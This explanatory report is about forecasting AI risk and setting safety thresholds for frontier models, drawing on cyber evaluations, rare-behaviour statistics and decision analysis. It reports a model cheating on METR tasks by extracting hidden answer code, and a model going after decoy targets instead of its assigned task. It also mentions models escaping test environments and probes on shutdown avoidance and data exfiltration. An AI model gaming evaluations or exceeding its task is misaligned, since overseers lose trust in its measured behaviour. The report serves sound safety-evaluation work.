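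AISI's simulated company networks are closer to a real attack than most benchmarks, because the model has to carry out a whole sequence of steps by itself. The small network, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second network, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that estimates can change without a new model release.

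AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and again nobody was defending the network. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", although the people who designed the test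 knew the models as well as almost anyone outside the companies.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures gave little warning of the successes that followed. Researchers had already debated this kind of jump in smaller tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and argued that extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

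If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 52% of the time. A developer should therefore record partial progress, such as the average number of steps completed, as well as whether the model finished. This gives an earlier warning, though perhaps only slightly earlier when the underlying skill is improving as fast as it did in 2026.

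### When the measurements stop working

A trend can also fail because the tests no longer measure anything useful. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks on its public page. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and when it removes its limit on text, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

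Cheating is a less obvious problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts, so a forecast that uses such a measurement depends partly on scoring decisions.

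Models may also have seen a test's answers during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company built a new version from 20 more recent flaws because it worried about contamination. The model did well on those too, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. The ability was real in this case, but a forecaster could not have known that from the first score alone.

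### Rare behaviour and the rule of three

Some harms depend less on when a model gains an ability than on how often it does something it usually avoids. A model might answer only one in a million requests for help with a poison. This behaviour would not show up in a small test, but it would appear soon after launch because so many people use the model.

The simplest tool for this is the rule of three. If a model fails each independent test with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

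$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer cannot tell from these tests whether it is. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure.

OpenAI's announcement about Astra includes a result that needs this treatment. OpenAI built tests with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The difference is very unlikely to be luck unless there were few tests. But how much risk could remain depends on the number of tests, which the announcement does not give. A hundred tests without an attempt would be consistent with a failure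 rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs of the same ten tasks are closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will lower the bound without making the model safer.

### Forecasting the worst query

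The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a test with no failures by measuring each query's probability of producing a dangerous response. A query that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth try. Some queries have much higher probabilities than others, and the spread among the highest indicates how high the maximum will be in a larger set of queries.

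They first convert each query's probability $p$ into a score, which rises as $p$ rises:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls along a roughly straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query among $n$, they look for the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Putting $S = 1/n$ into the equation gives

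$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

and reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability:

$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

Suppose a developer finds that the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If $p$ is the worst query's chance, then in this method each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, here three quarters. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 2%. A service that received 100 million similar queries a day would get one with at least a 2% chance about every minute and a half, although no dangerous answer had appeared in the test.

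The same line also gives the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one dangerous answer when the model answers every query once. Jones and colleagues found that this risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a dangerous answer, because many small chances add up.

The main experiments covered instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these, and compared the forecasts with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest, was off by an average of 2.4 orders. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which suggests that a minority of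 forecasts were very far off, mostly among tiny probabilities.

The direction of the errors matters at least as much, because an underestimate makes a risk look smaller than it is. The new method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. The gap was even larger in forecasts of how often queries would exceed a set level of danger that none had reached in the test. The new method was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, and the simpler one by a factor of more than two thousand.

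Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out, with 100,000 sets of background instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent.

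The method's most fragile assumption is that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The line is also fitted to only ten points, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. No experiment went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a hundred-thousandfold increase. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast with real queries during deployment, which would reduce most of these problems, but only once the model is already in use.

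### The record of forecasters

When there is no trend or test to extrapolate from, a developer can ask a panel of people to forecast when the risk will arrive. Usually, each member gives a median date and a range, such as the dates by which they think the risk has a 20% and an 80% chance of having arrived, and the developer combines the answers. The forecasters' track record is simple to check in principle, because the actual date should fall within that range about 60% of the time.

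Forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, as the institute reported that year in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

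The same institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is more relevant to a security framework. Most of its participants did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in spring 2025. The median expert thought this ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Nobody can score that estimate, because no such epidemic has happened. Experts who misjudged when models would gain the ability could still be right about how much it raises the risk, since a test of laboratory knowledge leaves out most of what an attacker would have to do.

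This record is biased because early checks catch more forecasts that were too slow. A forecast of 2035 for a milestone can be proved too slow in 2025, but it can't be proved too fast until 2035. Short-term forecasts are a fairer test, and they have missed in both directions. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of that year. In August, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the best score was about 75%.

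The best-documented short-term forecast comes from a METR staff member and appears in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. By February, the best model had reached roughly 12 hours, though with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The forecaster already considered the prediction much too low and now guessed more than 100 hours.

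METR's November update allows a rough check of the forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the update, puts the horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was clearly too low, but the result was at the edge of the January range. The February revision, made after one surprising model, now seems too high, although a few weeks of the year remain and a horizon this long is hard to measure.

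Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, had identified the same pace and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared by November.

These cases are too few to give a reliable correction factor. They suggest, however, that a risk may well arrive before a panel's median date, so developers should pay more attention to the early end of the range.

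### What a usable estimate looks like

An estimate is useful if the people preparing for the risk can act on it and can tell when it is wrong. It therefore needs a range of dates rather than a single date, the assumption most likely to make it wrong, and a sign that would show that assumption had failed.

Suppose that in February 2026 a developer had been worried about an attack skill three doublings away. AISI's faster trend would have put its arrival at 14 months and the slower one at 24. But a model can arrive well ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did by seven months. Allowing for a lead that large would have cut the earliest estimate to 7 months. Allowing for 13 months, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, would have cut it to about one month.

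| Basis of the estimate | Range | Assumption most likely to break | Sign that it has broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in an attack skill, three doublings away | 7 to 24 months | Progress continues at a rate seen before | A new model comes in more than three months ahead of the line, or passes nearly all the longest tasks |
| Worst query in 100,000, forecast at 2% | 0.2% to 20%, a factor of ten either way | Users will ask the kinds of question that the testers asked | Monitoring finds a kind of query missing from the test, or a failure rate above the range |
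| January 2026 panel of one on software tasks | 15 to 40 hours by December | The recent doubling time holds | A model reaches the median early in the year |

The three-month limit in the first row is a judgement. A lower limit would cause more false alarms, and a higher one would reduce lead time. The developer then uses the range to set its safety margin and budget, both of which should allow for the early end of the range as well as the middle.

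Before it tests the next model, the developer should write down what would count as a sign of a faster trend, because it is too easy afterwards to dismiss a surprising result as a single exceptional model. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trends, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A developer in that position may have to prepare for the faster trend before it knows which is true, because waiting for more models would use up the time left before the risk arrives.

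## Dividing effort between known flaws and unobserved risks

A developer that prepares early for a risk uses staff time and computing power that could have gone into fixing flaws it already knows about. If the risk never arrives, much of that work will be wasted. But if the developer waits until it is sure the risk is real, it may not have time to build a defence.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, so many others depend on it that it is hard to change. For example, email's designers did not make senders prove who they were, which would have been a fairly small change in the early 1980s. By the time spam and fraud made the need obvious, much of the world was using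 email, and engineers have been adding partial fixes ever since. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent can limit what the agent may reach much more easily before customers have built their businesses around it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early costs money and can entrench ineffective measures. Some companies have already faced this choice. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards, without waiting for a case of harm, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

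### The case for fixing known flaws first

Flaws in published software usually get an entry in CVE, a public numbering system. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A second count, by the website CVE.ICU, was slightly lower at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The total passed the June forecast in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* well before the end of the year.

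Most of these flaws are in ordinary software, not AI models. But a frontier developer's network runs on ordinary software, and so do the systems its agents use. Someone trying to steal a model would probably start with an unpatched server, and a model trying to escape a test environment might do the same.

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws has 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of the total, and the firm says this share has been stable. The percentage is only a rough guide, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard for these figures, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in the software, and the catalogues date a flaw from when they list it, possibly long after the first attack.

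It is also unclear how much attacks have increased. Google's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). But a count in The Next Web of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication rose only from 194 to roughly 200 in a year. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack.

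Estimates of how long defenders have to respond vary widely. VulnCheck puts the median time from publication to exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). The two firms are probably counting different sets of attacks. Many organisations would be too slow by either estimate. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the known exploited flaws they had detected (Sultan, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, 2026).

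A case from November shows how little time developers can have to fix known flaws. OpenEMR is a medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of it online as decoys. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of their receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days, VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. A developer that neglects flaws like these to prepare for a hypothetical attack leaves its system exposed to attacks that are already well documented.

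AI has also made the backlog of unfixed flaws much larger. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic records flaws it reports to open-source projects. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The programme has therefore done more good than the ledger suggests, but the figures for open-source software are still poor.

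Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader argument against trying to prevent harms that nobody has seen. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Their follow-up essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with government restrictions on what AI companies may release. It argues that restrictions burden companies and ordinary users, who have done nothing wrong, to stop a few people who might. It adds that restrictions delay the risks by a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up, and that a government that wanted more time would have to keep extending its controls.

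Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When the first internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, while governments left access to computers unrestricted.

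This argument is about what governments should force companies to do, so it applies less directly to a company deciding what to do with its own model. Kapoor and Narayanan are also better described as opposing restriction than preparation, since many of the measures they recommend are forms of early action. They want work to start now on better screening of synthetic DNA orders and on help for poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids.

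### The case for acting early

Resilience helps less against irreversible harms, because recovery might fail. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful and that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Societies recovered, but no one can take back a pathogen once it has started to spread.

Defences can also take longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. Stelling and colleagues found that, for the risk of losing control of a model, companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. More money may not produce a research result by a given date.

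The Glasswing backlog supports this side too. The ability to find flaws grew enormously within months, while volunteers still had to check and repair them by hand. Funding more maintainers in 2024, or building better tools for testing fixes, would have meant spending money to prepare for a surge in reports that nobody had yet seen. It would have been a good investment, although that is easier to say in hindsight.

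The two sides disagree largely because they differ on how likely a new kind of harm is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* contrasts a view of AI as a powerful technology spreading through fallible institutions with a view of it as a path to autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. People who hold the first view usually expect fewer unprecedented disasters. No measurement can yet settle how likely such disasters are, but a developer can work out how much its decision depends on that likelihood.

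### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for the coming year and is considering three ways to divide it. The losses below are invented and could be in millions of dollars. A plan that neglects known flaws loses more to ordinary attacks, and one that neglects unobserved risks loses more if such a risk occurs. The last two columns give each plan's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best plan would have lost in the same circumstances.

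| Plan | Effort on known flaws | Loss if no new risk arrives | Loss if one arrives | Regret if none arrives | Regret if one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 210 | 0 | 135 |
| B | 60% | 20 | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 30% | 45 | 75 | 35 | 0 |

If $p$ is the chance that a new risk arrives, the expected losses are

$$L_A = 10 + 200p, \qquad L_B = 20 + 70p, \qquad L_C = 45 + 30p$$

Plans A and B have the same expected loss when $130p = 10$, which gives a chance of about 7.7%. Plans B and C have the same expected loss when $40p = 25$, which gives 62.5%. Plan A is therefore best below 7.7%, B between 7.7% and 62.5%, and C above 62.5%. Two managers who put the chance at 15% and 50% should both choose B, even though their estimates are far apart.

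A manager who will not name a probability can compare the plans by maximum regret, which is the most by which each could turn out worse than the best choice. The maximum regret is 135 for plan A, 15 for plan B and 35 for plan C, so plan B has the smallest.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this one. Analysts start with a set of plans and run each through a large number of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, revise it to do better in them, and run it again. Analysts more commonly start with their best estimate of the future and look for the plan that suits it. Water agencies in the western United States have used robust decision making to plan for droughts whose likelihood nobody could agree on.

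The example above has only two futures and one set of losses. Changing the losses shows how far plan B can be trusted.

| Change to the example | A is best | B is best | C is best | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 7.7% | 7.7% to 62.5% | above 62.5% | B (15) |
| A new risk does ten times the damage | below 0.8% | 0.8% to 6.3% | above 6.3% | C (35) |
| Known flaws cost twice as much | below 15.4% | above 15.4% | never | B (20) |
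| Early defences work half as well | below 15.4% | above 15.4% | never | B (10) |

In the second row, the extra losses of 200, 70 and 30 from a new risk are multiplied by ten. Plan C then has the smallest maximum regret, and it has the lowest expected loss even if the chance of a new risk is only 7%. B and C tie on maximum regret when a new risk does only one and a half times the original damage, and C's is smaller when the damage is any greater.

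This sensitivity is also a weakness. Because regret doesn't depend on likelihood, anyone can get more money for a favored scenario by inventing a larger catastrophe. A developer should therefore ask for a threat model before entering a very large loss in the table, and check the result against the break-even chances.

In the last row, defences built in advance save only half as much as the developer hoped, compared with plan A, perhaps because they protect against the wrong version of the risk. Plan B still does well, but there is no longer any reason to choose plan C. If the defences were useless, plan A would be best whatever the chance of a new risk. Sceptics of early action can therefore accept that a disaster is likely and still oppose preparing for it, if they think nobody knows enough to prepare properly.

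None of this works for a harm from an unnamed category, because the developer has neither a loss nor a probability to enter.

### Mosca's inequality

The regret example is about how much to spend on preparation. Cryptographers have a simple rule for when to start. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. No publicly known machine can do this yet, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed that an organisation should worry if

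$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is how long its data must stay secret, $y$ is how long it will take to move to new encryption, and $z$ is the time until someone can break the old kind.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, replacing its encryption will take 10 years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 20 years away. The hospital will send its last records under the old encryption in year 10. Those records must stay secret until year 35, but an attacker could read them from year 20. The hospital is already late, because even records it sends today will be exposed for their last five years.

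The migration to quantum-resistant cryptography is under way but uneven. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards almost eight years later, in August 2024. A draft NIST plan from November 2024 would end approval of the older public-key algorithms after 2035, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set the same year as its target for completing the move. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare used quantum-resistant key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. A few browser makers and network companies could make much of that change by themselves. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, had barely begun to change by then, partly because so many separate devices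 and organisations have to support the new ones.

The migration also shows the danger of acting too early. One of the candidate algorithms, SIKE, had survived several years of public examination when, in 2022, two researchers broke a version of it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have been less secure than before. Browsers now commonly combine a new algorithm with an old one, so an attacker has to break both. This takes slightly more computing time but protects against moving too early or too late.

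### Applying the rule to stolen model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. A stolen copy can also become more dangerous over time, as people learn to get more out of it. Mosca's inequality therefore applies with a few substitutions. Let $x$ be how long the weights would give a thief something not freely available, $y$ the time needed to build strong enough security, and $z$ the time until someone could do serious harm with a copy.

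If $x$ is 12 months, $y$ is 18 and $z$ is 24, then $x + y$ is 30 months, which exceeds $z$ by six, so the developer should have started six months ago. A thief who stole a copy in month 18, just before the new security was ready, could do serious harm with it from month 24, and the copy would remain valuable until month 30.

The value of $x$ depends on the ability in question. On cyber tasks, where open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a stolen model soon loses its advantage. If $x$ is six months, the developer in the example would have to start today. For help with biological weapons, the developer might want the weights to stay secret for much longer, at least until companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders properly.

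Two differences from encryption affect how a developer should use the rule. First, new models keep replacing old ones, and a new model may be dangerous on the day its training ends. Security then has to be ready by that day, however soon the model will go out of date, so the condition for acting now is $y \ge z$. Second, the developer has some control over $z$. Unlike a bank awaiting quantum computers, it can postpone training a model until it is able to protect it. If it is unwilling to wait, it should take $z$ from the early end of its forecast.

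### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce losses from both known flaws and unobserved risks. In the worked example, suppose the developer finds a plan D that loses 15 if no new risk arrives and 85 if one does. Plan D is better than plan B in both cases, so the developer can drop B without estimating the chance of a new risk. Plan D is also the best of the remaining plans when that chance is between 3.8% and 75%, a wider range than B had. Looking for such measures is probably a better use of a manager's time than arguing about probabilities.

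The ability to patch quickly is a good candidate for effort because it helps with both known flaws and unobserved risks. Cornelißen advises software teams to know which of their services outsiders can reach, automate routine updates and keep a reliable set of tests, so that an update does not wait for weeks. A team that can safely change its software in a day can fix the flaws in this month's list and respond to an attack that nobody predicted. Narrow permissions for agents and layered defences around a developer's model help in the same way.

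Kapoor and Narayanan's biological measures also qualify, since screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, separates resilience measures that are useful whatever course AI takes from those that assume people will keep control of it. A developer worried about losing control of a model should not count the second kind as preparation.

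RAND makes a commercial argument for this kind of spending. If damaging AI incidents become common, firms and countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could overtake those that adopted it first. A developer could use this argument to defend its security budget to people who doubt a catastrophe will happen.

A team can easily justify almost any work it already wanted to do by calling it preparation for unobserved risks. A reasonable check is to make the team name one such risk and explain which step of it the work would stop. Quick patching passes this check for an attack on a power grid, but not for a model that gives accurate advice on growing a pathogen.

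Known-flaw work can also free up effort if the developer chooses its fixes well. If attackers use only one or two flaws in a hundred, treating every flaw as equally urgent wastes most of the work. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to set deadlines by asking four questions:

- Can an attacker reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws?
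- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or full control?

In the worst case, the deadline is three days. But the catalogue can lag behind attacks. On 4 December it still contained none of the OpenEMR flaws that attackers had been using for weeks. So a developer that cuts back on patching needs to keep some capacity for flaws that turn out to matter more than they first seemed to.

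### The cost of false alarms

Maintainers of open-source software have dealt with more false alarms than most people in 2026. The volunteers who maintain the curl software library decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Across the Glasswing ledger, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Duplicates take maintainers time to handle even when they are accurate. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, but VulnCheck questions this figure because it is unclear how duplicates and withdrawn findings count towards it.

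Checking findings before sending them shifts this burden back to the people who report them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Sorting red-team findings in stages has the same effect inside a company.

For unobserved risks, a low rate of false alarms is the wrong target. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. A developer that acts on a series of 5% risks will be right to do so, but in about 19 cases out of 20 nothing would have happened. Staff and customers will see a long run of unnecessary delays and blocked requests, and may stop taking the warnings seriously. Curl's maintainers changed their rules under similar pressure.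 Since 26 October, they have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where more people can help assess them, and have kept the private channel for serious flaws.

A developer can limit these downsides by matching the precaution to the strength of the evidence. Limiting a new feature to a few hundred customers for two weeks causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a fairly weak warning can justify it. Cancelling a model is disruptive and hard to reverse, so it should require much stronger evidence.

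## Setting thresholds and safety margins in advance

A developer that waits for an alarming test result before deciding how to respond will be under pressure to release the model anyway. By then, staff have spent months on it, customers are expecting it, and anyone who wants to release it can argue that the result is less serious than it looks. Many frameworks try to settle the response in advance with if-then commitments: if a model reaches a specified level of ability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or will stop. Anthropic's first policy took this form in 2023, although the company changed its approach in 2026.

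### From a harm to a rule

The attack on a power grid illustrates, with invented figures, how a developer writes such a commitment. The developer first picks the harm, here a blackout that criminals cause with a model's help. It then writes a three-step threat model, in which the criminals start by finding a software flaw and end by reaching the machines that switch the current.

Next the developer chooses a risk indicator, a sign of danger that it can measure before anyone attempts the crime, such as the model's 50% time horizon on attack tasks. Suppose its experts conclude that a model able to handle 40-hour tasks could guide a small criminal group through all three steps. The capability threshold is then 40 hours. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses two kinds of test at this stage. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that, if reached, suggest the model may have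 reached the capability threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, check whether those scores reflect the model's real capability.

The developer also names the safeguards it will need and sets a pass mark for each on a safeguard indicator, which measures how well the safeguard works. For example, it might give ten professional testers two weeks each to get a working attack out of the protected model, and allow no more than one to succeed. OpenAI lists other possible indicators, such as how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (an input that gets around a model's refusals) and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. A more recent indicator is how quickly monitoring raises an alert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to do this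 within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using about 20% extra computing.

OpenAI used to measure safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model to see whether it scored lower. The 2025 framework drops this method as flawed. A model that refuses the test questions will score lower, but the score is a poor measure of how long its refusals would hold against a determined attacker.

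Finally, the commitment has to specify what the company will stop doing if the safeguards are not ready. Halting release is not enough, because a model can do damage inside the company or be stolen before release. OpenAI therefore has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place before its release. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development as well. Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

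### How large the margin has to be

A developer that starts building safeguards only when a model reaches the capability threshold will finish too late. It needs a warning level lower down, and the safety margin between the two has to cover three delays. A model may pass the warning level just after a test, so nobody notices until the next one. The safeguards then take time to build. Weak elicitation may also hide part of the model's ability, so that its true level is ahead of its measured one. In months, the margin is

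$$m = t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{hidden}}$$

Suppose the developer tests every 3 months, needs 4 months to build the safeguards, and believes that its tests lag 2 months behind the model's true ability. The margin is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 months. If the task length that models can handle doubles every $d$ months, a threshold of $T$ hours gives a warning level of

$$W = \frac{T}{2^{m/d}}$$

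If task length doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of $2^{9/4}$, or about 4.8, in 9 months. A 40-hour threshold therefore needs a warning level of 8.4 hours.

| Month | Event | Measured ability | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The best model passes the warning level just after a test | 8.4 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 3 | The next test reveals this, and work on the safeguards begins | 14.1 hours | 20 hours |
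| 7 | The safeguards are ready | 28.3 hours | 40 hours |

In month 7 the model would still score well below the threshold on the tests. The safeguards would have come only just in time, but a manager who took the scores at face value would think they had come early.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubles every 3 months, it grows eightfold in 9 months, and the warning level falls to 5 hours. Forecasts of AI progress have mostly underestimated its speed, so the shorter doubling time is safer to plan with.

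| Case | Margin | Warning level, doubling every 4 months | Warning level, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9 months | 8.4 hours | 5 hours |
| Tests every month | 7 months | 11.9 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Safeguards take 8 months to build | 13 months | 4.2 hours | 2 hours |
| A model arrives 7 months ahead of trend | 16 months | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |

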